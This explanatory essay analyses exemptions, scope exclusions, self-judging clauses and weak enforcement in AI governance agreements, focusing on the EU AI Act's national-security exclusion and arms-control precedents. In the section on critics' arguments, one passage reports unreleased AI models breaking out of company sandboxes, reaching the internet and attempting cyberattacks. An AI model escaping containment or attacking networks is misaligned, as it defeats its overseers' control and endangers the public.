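# Loopholes, national-security exemptions and vague enforcement clauses in AI governance agreements

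## What kinds of clause let a state avoid an AI rule?

AI governance agreements are texts in which governments, companies or both set out how they will develop, test or use artificial intelligence. They range from statutes with heavy fines to short declarations that ministers sign at a summit. Most contain wording that lets a government avoid a rule. They may exclude defence or national security, leave a duty to the government's own judgement, or name nobody who could enforce it. Lawyers have many names for these clauses, and the names matter because two clauses that look alike can leave a government with different duties.

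### What "binding" means in four kinds of text

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states under international law. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties, a text can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation", so a "pact" or an "accord" may qualify. A state becomes a party by consenting to the treaty, which for most large treaties means ratifying it after signature. The Vienna Convention then obliges the state to perform the treaty in good faith and bars it from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. "Binding" here means that the state owes the other parties a legal duty, even if no court or inspector enforces it.

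The EU AI Act of 2024 is a *regulation*, a law that applies directly in every EU member state without national parliaments having to copy it into their own statutes. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most other countries' efforts. Because the Act is binding, a company that breaches it can be fined, and a court will hear the dispute.

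States adopt *political declarations* without intending to create law, though the texts often read like treaties. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies and clarifies international law, is drafting guidance on them. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the drafting committee's provisional definition of such a text as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee included "as such" because a declaration may still have effects in a country's own law or count as evidence of how states read a treaty. A government that ignores a declaration breaks a political promise and may damage its reputation, but the declaration itself gives nobody a legal claim.

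A *voluntary pledge* is a promise that a company or government chooses to make, either on its own or by signing an optional code. Pledges can become legally binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, allows a company facing proceedings to offer commitments to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for general-purpose AI. The office can make those commitments binding and fine the company for breaking them.

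A rule's legal form does not always show how much force it has in practice. A Japanese expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) said that those who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". A Canadian expert interviewed for the same paper said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because major developers have not signed it.

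### One rule, rewritten

Suppose a treaty says that "parties shall test frontier models before deployment." Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. As written, the rule is strict because it covers every frontier model that a party deploys, including those of its army and intelligence services.

A **scope exclusion** takes some activity outside the rule. In the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope". The EU AI Act also excludes military, defence and national-security systems. If the invented rule included the clause *this treaty does not apply to national defence*, a government could put an untested model into its army's targeting software without announcing it, giving a reason or meeting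 any condition.

A **narrow definition** can have the same effect less visibly, because the wording of the rule stays the same. Legislators often define advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's 2025 statute on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, whereas the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. If the invented treaty adopted the Californian threshold, a government could deploy an untested model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, even though that model would exceed the EU threshold.

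Definitions can also depend on a system's intended purpose. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the term "safety component", one of the routes by which an AI system counts as high-risk. A system performs a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software for convenience or performance optimisation is excluded, even when it is part of a regulated product. Legislators reasoned that the old wording covered systems whose risk did not justify the burden, and they may well be right. But whether a system counts as a safety component now depends a good deal on how its provider describes it.

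An **exception** lets a party depart from a rule that applies to it, if stated conditions are met. The same 2026 regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but makes an exception for authorities acting under domestic legal powers "to prevent, detect or investigate crime". The testing rule might continue: *except during an armed attack, provided that the party tests the model within ninety days*. A government under attack could then deploy the model before testing it, but would still have to test it within ninety days, and could not delay the test in peacetime.

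An exclusion keeps conduct outside a rule, while an exception permits conduct that the rule would otherwise forbid, though either can produce the same result. The international lawyers Bartels and Paddeu (2020) illustrate the difference with two killings. A ban on killing people doesn't cover mosquitoes, so swatting one needs no defence, while a person who kills in self-defence has done something the law normally forbids and must justify it. In practice, much of the difference lies in who has to prove what. Typically, a state that complains must show that the rule covers the conduct, and a state that relies on an exception must show that its conditions are met. *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule* (Viñuales 2016) distinguishes seven techniques for avoiding a rule and notes that the choice of label can also change how a tribunal interprets the clause and how far it defers to the government.

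Some clauses are hard to classify as exclusions or exceptions. The Council of Europe convention has a security clause in its article on scope, which suggests an exclusion. But the clause releases a party's national-security activities "with the understanding that" they respect international law, which looks more like a condition attached to an exception.

A **self-judging clause** is an exception that a state may use when it considers the conditions met. The best-known formula, "which it considers necessary", comes from trade law. Similar words appear in the Council of Europe convention, which requires a party to assess the need for a ban on certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. There the party's opinion triggers a duty, whereas a true self-judging exception lets a party's opinion release it from one. In the testing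 rule, such an exception would read *except where a party considers that testing would harm its security*. A government could then skip the test based on its own assessment. A court would have much less to review, because the exception depends on what the government thought, and not directly on whether it was right.

**Waivers** let an official decide, case by case, that a rule will not apply to a particular model. The EU's 2026 regulation gives the European Commission a similar power to "limit the application of specific requirements or obligations" where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection. This power is tighter than an ordinary waiver because it applies by type of product, and either the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments sit, can block its use within three months. A looser version for the testing rule would be *the responsible minister may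 release a model from testing in the public interest*. The minister could then exempt a single model while the rule still applied to all the others. How much such a clause weakens the rule depends almost entirely on how often ministers use it.

An **opt-out** is a clause that lets a state choose a weaker duty, or none, in part of the field an agreement covers. Parties to the Council of Europe convention must apply it to their public authorities, but for private companies they may instead declare that they will take "other appropriate measures", and they may amend that declaration at any time. If the testing rule had the same opt-out, a government could test the models its ministries build and ask private developers only for a published safety statement, as long as it could defend that as appropriate. Lawyers distinguish an opt-out from a *reservation*, a statement a state makes on joining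 that seeks to exclude or modify a provision for itself. The convention permits only one reservation, for federal states.

A **qualifier** is a word or phrase that makes the extent of a duty depend on judgement. The Council of Europe convention, which has a rule much like the invented one, obliges parties to have measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before first use. If the invented rule also said "where appropriate", a government could decide that testing is inappropriate for, say, models that only its own analysts use. It would still have to make that judgement in good faith, but "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so another party would find it hard to prove the judgement wrong.

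A **delayed start date** postpones a duty without weakening it. Under the original timetable, every rule in the AI Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The 2026 regulation moved the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow national preparation, so the delay need not reflect any wish to escape the rules. If the testing rule applied to a government only *from 2 August 2030*, that government could lawfully deploy untested models until then. ANother clause, on existing systems, would determine whether it could keep using them afterwards.

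A **withdrawal right** lets a party leave an agreement. Any party to the Council of Europe convention may withdraw "at any time", without giving reasons. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period. If the invented treaty had the same clause, a government that gave notice on 10 January would be bound by the testing rule until 1 May.

### When nobody can enforce the rule

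An enforcement clause specifies who checks compliance with a rule, what they may demand and what happens after a breach. If a treaty that requires testing lacks such a clause, a government that deploys an untested model still breaks the law, but the treaty gives no one a specific power to find out or respond.

The answers to four questions show how much an enforcement clause contains. The table gives them for the Council of Europe convention and for the powers the AI Office gained in 2026.

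| Question | Council of Europe convention | AI Office powers under the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | A body that each party sets up or designates at home; a conference of the parties receives reports | The AI Office, for the operators in its remit |
| What may they demand? | A report from each party within two years of joining, then periodically | Information, access to AI systems, entry to business premises |
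| What follows a breach? | For disputes between parties, negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice | Orders to comply, fines, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day |
| Can the state itself be penalised? | The text contains no penalty | Not as a member state: the powers run against operators, meaning those who supply or use AI systems |

A law can set very large fines for companies and still contain no sanction for the government that adopted it. In the EU, the founding treaties provide a separate sanction. The Commission can take a member state that fails to apply EU law to the Court of Justice, which can order the state to pay a financial penalty. Few international agreements have anything similar.

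### Using an exemption, exploiting a loophole, breaking the rule

An example shows how these three, which people often confuse, differ. Suppose the testing rule excludes national defence, and the army uses an untested model to plan its supply convoys. The government is *using an exemption* and complies with the treaty. A state also complies when it properly relies on an exception. *Permission to Act* (2020), an article on trade and investment law, treats exceptions as permissions that limit what the treaty commands in the first place. A state may also have a defence that the treaty doesn't mention. Bartels and Paddeu discuss circumstances such as necessity and *force majeure*, in which conduct can be incompatible with an obligation without being wrongful.

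Suppose that the army keeps the model on its own servers and lets the tax authority use it to choose whom to audit. The government argues that the model is still a defence system. This is *exploiting a loophole*, which means doing what the rule aims to prevent while staying within its words, whether or not the drafters intended the gap. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, worry about this kind of repurposing. The preamble to the AI Act brings a military system back under the Act once someone uses it for civilian or policing purposes, but they ask what guarantees compliance.

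The government is breaking the rule if the tax authority buys its own frontier model and deploys it untested, even if the contract is labelled "defence".

Whether a state has used a loophole or breached the agreement depends partly on who interprets the text. Treaty law calls for interpretation in good faith, and a tribunal might well conclude that tax audits were never "national defence" and that the government was in breach from the start. Without a tribunal, the government's own interpretation tends to stand.

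### How common such clauses are

The broadest recent evidence comes from the survey by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026. They mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the European Union. None of these places has its own frontier developer, so the sample excludes the United States and China. Their clearest example of a security carve-out is the EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national-security systems, and they add that "comparable carve-outs recur across the sample".

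The researchers deliberately left defence and national-security instruments out of their dataset because governments often do not publish them, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. The survey therefore supports the view that security exemptions are widespread among these jurisdictions, but only as an observation, not a count. It cannot show what share of laws contain an exemption or how often governments rely on one.

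Only 22 percent of the provisions the survey maps are in binding law. It found 136 provisions that, like the invented testing rule, deal with evaluating or verifying AI. Six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 allow or prescribe self-assessment. The great majority name a kind of test without setting a benchmark or defining failure, as does the invented rule. In most of these jurisdictions, the government could therefore leave a frontier model untested without a security exemption, because no binding AI rule requires the test.

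Enforcement provisions are also weak. Of 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three give both a deadline and a consequence. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. These figures describe only the texts, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone files the reports or carries out the tests.

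## Why do states write these clauses, and why do others accept them?

A government that asks for a security exemption may intend to comply with the rest of the agreement, and the governments that grant it may know what they are giving up. Defenders of exemptions cite secrecy, national survival, the risk of cheating and the need to get powerful states to sign.

### The case for exempting security

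A test report on an army's targeting model would tell a foreign intelligence service what the model can do and where it fails. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arming to assure a rival that it complies, but not so much that it endangers the state. They regard the difficulty of doing both as the main obstacle to arms control. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) applies the same reasoning to AI, small satellites and drones, and warns that transparency does more harm to a state's security when the tools used for monitoring are also better tools for spying. If that is right, a government may accept inspections of its civilian laboratories only because its military ones are exempt.

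The argument from survival is that if a tribunal wrongly forbids an army to use a model during a war, the country suffers the consequences, rather than the judges. Nuclear negotiators accepted a similar argument. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how states might leave an AI agreement, cites the withdrawal clause in START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arsenals. The clause let either side leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. START also had detailed rules and elaborate verification, so a strict treaty can include a survival clause.

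Fear of cheating is another reason to write exemptions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical. It adds that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A government that believes this expects to be the only party keeping the rule. An exemption limits that disadvantage by letting the government continue a military programme whatever its rival does.

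Finally, states may accept exemptions because a treaty cannot bind a state that stays out. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without some way to escape their obligations. States bargain hard over terms they expect to live with for decades, and being able to depart from those terms later lowers the stakes of the initial bargain. A smaller state can have good reason to accept an exemption it dislikes, because a treaty that binds only the civilian laboratories of the United States and China may protect it better than one that neither country joins.

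### The critics' case

Critics answer that the largest risks lie in what governments exempt. Armies and intelligence services have the strongest reasons to use AI for choosing targets and breaking into networks, and their secrecy makes mistakes hard for outsiders to discover. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, makes this complaint about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which proposes internal controls and outside audits against cyber, biological and chemical risks but does not regulate autonomous weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military systems need checks by several countries, whereas current AI commitments rely on self-verification. Even when leaders do address military AI, their promises can lack detail. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge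 of military AI*, reported that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, neither side explained how this would work.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that AI poses real security problems but argues that dropping safeguards does not make a country safer, partly because leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety for speed therefore gains a few months' advantage, while every country is left with models that nobody can reliably control.

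Recent incidents give the critics some support. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes powerful, unreleased models that broke out of their sandboxes inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. A model can evidently do harm before anyone sells it, and a military model might do the same. But outsiders cannot compare these company models with secret government systems, so the claim that the *largest* risks lie in the exempted part is inferred from the stakes and the secrecy and has not been measured. The critics must also assume that deleting the exemption would bring military models under the rule, but it might instead drive away the states that own them.

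### Wide coverage with an exemption, or narrow coverage without one

An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows what is at stake in that choice. Suppose that a strict treaty has no exemptions, and that states with 20% of the world's AI computing power join it. A looser treaty attracts states with 95% but exempts a share *e* of their computing power. The share of the world's computing power that the looser treaty constrains is

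0.95 × (1 − *e*).

The looser treaty constrains as much computing power as the strict one when its exemption *e* = 1 − 0.20/0.95, or about 79%, and more when the exemption is smaller. With a 10% exemption, it constrains 85.5% of the world's computing power, over four times the strict treaty's 20%, so on these figures a modest defence exemption is worth accepting.

Much depends on who sets *e*. Suppose state A holds 60 of the 95 percentage points, state B holds 25, and the remaining parties hold 10 and exempt nothing. The treaty lets each party declare which data centres serve national security, and nobody may check.

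| Declared exempt | Exempt share *e* | World computing power still constrained |
|---|---|---|
| A and B: 10% each | 9% | 86.5% |
| A: 90%, B: 10% | 59% | 38.5% |
| A and B: 90% each | 81% | 18.5% |

State A could reach 90% by listing the commercial data centres that train models its army also uses. The claim would have some basis, since *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree. State B then has a reason to do the same, because it does not want to be bound alone. Once it does, the looser treaty constrains less than the strict one, even though neither government has violated it.

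The calculation treats all computing power as equally risky, which the critics would dispute. Suppose that a tenth of the computing power under the strict treaty serves military purposes and carries ten times the ordinary risk. The strict treaty's 20 points then count as 38 when weighted for risk (18 ordinary points, plus 2 military points times ten). If the looser treaty exempts all military use, it must keep 38 ordinary points under the rule to match that, and the break-even exemption falls from 79% to 60%. This weakens the case for the looser treaty, but it still covers more risk-weighted computing power than the strict one if its exemption is small and honestly applied.

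### Vague wording and easy promises

Coverage also doesn't show whether a rule changes what anyone does. Two much-cited articles from the 1990s give conflicting interpretations of the fact that states seem to keep most of their treaties.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can verify this but defend it as a useful starting point. They argue that apparent violations are usually not deliberate defiance, and that ambiguity is one of their main causes. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and when they foresee a disagreement they cannot settle, they may cover it with "a formula that can mean what each party wants it to mean". Two governments can then read the same words differently in good faith.

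Drafters sometimes have good reason to be vague. The parties may not agree on enough to write a precise rule, and if they trust those who will apply it, a broad standard may serve the rule's purpose better than a long list. Precision also creates loopholes, because states can infer that anything missing from a list of forbidden acts is allowed. Arms control treaties have varied widely in length, from the two or three pages of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to START, which was the size of a telephone book.

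A Soviet radar dispute described by Chayes and Chayes shows how a government can exploit ambiguity. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably permitted, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence encouraged the Soviet Union to put a later radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States regularly accused the Soviet Union of arms-control violations, and Chayes and Chayes consider the Krasnoyarsk radar the only one that was not open to argument.

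Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that it proves little. They imagine a school-board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after their rehearsals are cut. She overlooks that the orchestras now play easier pieces. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep. The important measure is a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

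The first SALT agreement, of 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but allowed more missiles on submarines. SALT II cut launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Complying with these terms took little sacrifice. States repeatedly violated the much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules on a larger scale.

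Downs and colleagues also show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if each violation brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. START and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 are hard for the theory to explain because both made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues concede this, though they doubt how deep those cuts were, given that the Soviet system was collapsing anyway.

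Exemptions and qualifiers therefore make a good compliance record hard to interpret. An AI agreement that excludes armies and requires tests only "where appropriate" might never be violated because it requires little. Neither article settles whether loose wording itself lowers compliance, which would require statistical tests.

### Why an exception should cost something

Flexibility can also be a sign that negotiators took an agreement seriously. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and argues that states fit each agreement's details to the problem it addresses. Governments that fear an uncertain future leave themselves ways to renegotiate, escape or withdraw. Powerful states ask for special rights before they contribute more than others. Elsewhere in the same book, *The Continent of International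 Law*, she explains even imprecise wording and reservations as rational choices by states that want to cooperate.

A gap in a treaty doesn't prove bad faith, but a clause can suit the governments that designed it and still leave the public badly protected. Koremenos found that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, which weakens any claim that negotiators need escape clauses.

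An *escape clause*, the subject of Rosendorff and Milner's article, is an exception that lets a state suspend an obligation for a time without breaking the agreement. They argue that such clauses work only if using them costs something. Their model has three quantities:

- *B* is what a government gains by departing from the rule now.
- *k* is the cost of using the clause, such as compensation to the other party.
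- *K* is what the government would lose if it broke the agreement and cooperation ended for good.

If *k* ≤ *K*, the government follows the rule while *B* < *k*. When *B* ≥ *k*, it uses the clause, incurs *k*, and then returns to the rule. If *k* > *K*, *k* is too high for the clause to be useful, and the government breaks the agreement as soon as *B* > *K*.

In a hypothetical case, a government would lose 10 points by breaching an agreement and 4 by using a clause that lets it depart from a rule. If departing from the rule would gain it 2 points, it keeps the rule. If the gain is 7, or even 30, it uses the clause and stays in the agreement, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. If using the clause would instead mean a loss of 15, a gain of 12 leads to an outright breach. If using the clause carries no loss, the government departs from the rule whenever it gains anything by doing so,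 and the agreement restrains nobody.

Trade practice offers some loose support. A country that uses the escape clause in the main trade agreement has to negotiate compensation or face retaliation. The American version of that procedure produced 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and thirteen industries obtained protection. Duties against "dumped" imports, meaning goods sold below fair value, are usually less burdensome for a government to impose, and governments worldwide used that route more than two thousand times in roughly three decades. The counts cover different countries and periods, so they at most suggest that governments prefer the less burdensome route.

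Most security exemptions for AI seem to set *k*, the penalty for using the clause, close to zero. A scope exclusion, for example, requires no notice, compensation or end date. The model also requires the penalty to be visible, so that other states can tell a permitted departure from cheating, whereas the argument for secrecy requires it to stay hidden. The analogy with trade is also imperfect, because governments can lower a tariff again but may not be able to undo the harm from an untested AI model. Rosendorff and Milner give defenders a good argument for temporary exceptions that carry a penalty, but hardly one for a permanent exclusion that a state can use without telling anyone. How a drafter could attach a penalty without exposing secrets is a separate problem.

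### Do great powers accept limits only as equals?

Some analysts doubt that any wording could bring the United States and China into a serious agreement yet. One is McGuire (2026), who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either at a time of overall parity or after one side concluded that it could not win.

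SALT II, START and New START (2010) set the same caps for both sides on the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missiles but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, an area where the United States led. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. McGuire attributes this imbalance to Mikhail Gorbachev's belief that his country could no longer afford the arms race.

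Some of his examples are poor fits for parity. He counts the 1963 test ban because both sides had already carried out many tests, but the United States still had several times as many warheads. For the ABM Treaty, he weighs an American lead in technology against a Soviet lead in deployment. If any advantage can offset any other, nearly every signed treaty will look like parity, because governments seldom sign terms they think are unbalanced. Where the imbalance is too obvious to explain away, the condition about giving up covers it. The evidence also comes from eight treaties between the same two rivals.

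McGuire considers only bilateral agreements and so leaves out the Washington Naval Treaty, under which Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan's later violations showed that it had not given up competing. Great powers have therefore accepted unequal limits, although this example suggests such limits may not last.

The same record has rival explanations. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible because each side becomes less sure what the other will do. The INF Treaty would also fit that account, since Gorbachev had taken power only two years earlier.

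The parity claim is more convincing when it is limited to deep agreements. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, so a much weaker China could agree without cutting anything. The proposal is deliberately shallow, and Lewis offers it mainly to allow time for talks. There is no comparable precedent for a deep limit on the technology that the weaker side hopes to use to catch up.

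### What the race does to the incentives

McGuire puts American AI laboratories six months to a year ahead of China's and says that China still believes it can overtake them. He thinks both governments care about reducing AI risks but care more about leading. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any slowdown that fixes it in second place, and want Washington to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. Chinese experts quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) already see the American debate about slowing down as a plan to preserve the American lead, so even a sincere proposal will meet suspicion.

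In the escape-clause model, a race raises *B* because a few months of unrestricted work might decide who leads. It can also lower *K*, because a government that expects to win or lose outright has less to gain from years of future cooperation. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

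Rosendorff and Milner show that when states value the future less, using the clause must also become less burdensome, or they will break the agreement. But states use a clause more often when it is less burdensome. Racing states may therefore sign only if exemptions carry almost no burden, and they will then have a strong incentive to use them. In the illustrative treaty, *e* would rise towards 79%.

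However, both *B* and *K* can change. If Abiri is right that leads disappear within months, governments overestimate *B*. Shared danger raises *K*, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, finds some evidence of it. The US and Chinese governments both worry about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 they agreed on the need for human control over those decisions.

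So far that shared worry has produced only modest commitments. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no verification or enforcement and do not restrict either side's AI development, so neither government needed a security exemption.

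## What does the EU AI Act's national-security exclusion permit?

The EU AI Act's exclusion for AI that serves only military, defence or national-security purposes applies even to the Act's bans. For example, Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits software that infers people's political opinions from their faces. An intelligence service that used such software only for national security would not breach the Act, though it might breach other laws. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments changed many of the Act's dates and definitions but not the exclusion.

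### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under the first of the exclusion's three sentences, the Act does not apply "to areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect the member states' legal powers "concerning national security". The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, so the first half would hold even if the Act left it out. The second half is less clear. A government can take it to mean that no decision about security ever falls under the Act, while a court could read it as restating a treaty rule whose limits the court itself decides.

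The second sentence has more practical effect. It excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act can cover a program in one office but not in another. It applies "with or without modification", so an agency does not have to adapt a product to benefit. An intelligence service may therefore use commercial face-matching software outside the Act, even though such software is rarely designed only for intelligence work. The European Commission's website gives a narrower impression, describing the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes.

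The main limit on the exclusion is the word "exclusively". A system used for both national security and immigration control falls under the Act, at least for immigration control. But Article 2(3) does not require an agency to declare or record its purpose, so the limit depends heavily on how the agency describes what it is doing.

The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the activity, so a private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service is exempt from the Act, as is the service itself. The quoted phrase is the most disputed in the article because the EU's highest court has treated the involvement of private companies as a reason to apply EU law.

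The third sentence excludes systems that have not been placed on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU, again exclusively for security purposes. The Act normally applies to foreign suppliers if their systems' output is used in the EU. Without this sentence, it could have covered a foreign company that analysed satellite images on its own servers and sent the results to an EU country's army.

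The Act does not define national security. Article 2(3) also lacks a phrase like "which it considers necessary", so the exclusion is not self-judging, and a court can decide for itself whether a use served national security. Getting the question to a court is difficult, because an agency can rely on the exclusion without telling anyone.

The second and third sentences mention AI *systems* but not general-purpose AI *models*, the large models on which developers build many systems. The drafters named both when they excluded scientific research in Article 2(6), so the omission may matter. A company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market presumably must still meet the Act's obligations for models after a defence ministry becomes a customer. To exempt a model built solely for a ministry, a government might have to rely on the vaguer first sentence.

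### When a system has more than one use

Much AI is dual use, and recital 24 explains how the exclusion treats it. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create duties by themselves. Recital 24 covers three situations:

- If someone uses a security system for another purpose, even temporarily, the system enters the Act. Whoever uses it that way should make it comply.
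- If a company sells a system for both security and other purposes, the system is inside the Act from the start and the company should make it comply. Security agencies may still use it for security without following the Act.
- If an agency takes a system sold for civilian or police work and uses it for security, that use is outside the Act.

Suppose a company sells a program that compares faces on live camera feeds with a list of wanted people. Its only customer is a domestic intelligence service, which uses the program to look for foreign agents. The Act does not apply to the program, so it does not require the company to test the program's accuracy or document its training data, or the service to get permission before using it.

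The service then lends the program to the police for a weekend so they can look for a murder suspect at a railway station. The Act now applies to the program, and the police are responsible for making it comply, although they did not build it and may not have its technical documents. They also need a national law that permits such searches, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and approval from a court or independent authority. Article 5 would forbid the search if they were looking for a shoplifter. The Act stops applying when the police return the program on Monday.

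The case is harder if the service keeps the program, runs the search itself and gives the police a name. The search should still fall under the Act, because the exclusion depends on the purpose, whoever operates the cameras, and the purpose is still to catch a murderer. But if the suspect once belonged to an extremist group, the service can say that it was looking for a threat to the state, and an outsider would need its internal records to show otherwise. A government that used this claim as a pretext would be breaking the rule. It would have a better argument if it really was investigating the suspect for both reasons, though the word "exclusively" in the exclusion counts against it.

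### Does the exclusion conflict with the EU court's rulings?

Governments base the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 cites this article and adds that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. It also calls international law the more suitable framework for military uses.

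The Court of Justice of the European Union had already rejected a broad version of this argument in two judgments of October 2020. One of these, *Privacy International*, concerned a British law that let ministers order telephone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about people's communications. The British government argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the agencies wanted the data for national security. The Court disagreed because the law made private companies process data, which EU law regulated, and a security purpose alone did not exempt that processing. It then held that the general and indiscriminate transfer of such data was unlawful.

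*La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain communications data. The Court again held that EU law applied, but it allowed governments to do more. A state facing a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time, if a court or independent body can review the order. In both cases, governments kept considerable security powers but had to justify them.

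The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) departs from this case law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, she notes, the Court treated only purely governmental activity as outside EU law. Once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, the Court can review what the state does. Article 2(3), by contrast, excludes security activities regardless of who carries them out. She considers the Court's case law part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above statutes such as the AI Act. She therefore expects the case law to prevail if the two conflict, though she qualifies this with "arguably" and no court has yet ruled on the point.

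One reply is that, under Article 4(2), national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state even when its security service hires a contractor. Few intelligence services can build all their own software, so if EU law applied whenever they used a private supplier, the treaty's reservation would cover very little.

Another reply is that in both cases the Court was interpreting an existing privacy directive that already governed the companies' conduct. It held that a security purpose did not exempt that conduct from the directive. It did not hold that every new EU law must cover security contractors, and legislators are usually free to regulate less than the treaties allow. This seems to be a serious problem for Vogiatzoglou's argument, at least if the aim is to have the exclusion struck down. A ruling that interprets the exclusion narrowly seems more plausible.

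The Court's case law gives some support for a narrow interpretation of the exclusion. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court linked national security to activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. It treated the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime as a matter of *public* security. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes protection against threats to public security, so the Act would still cover police work against those threats even if a government relabelled it as national security.

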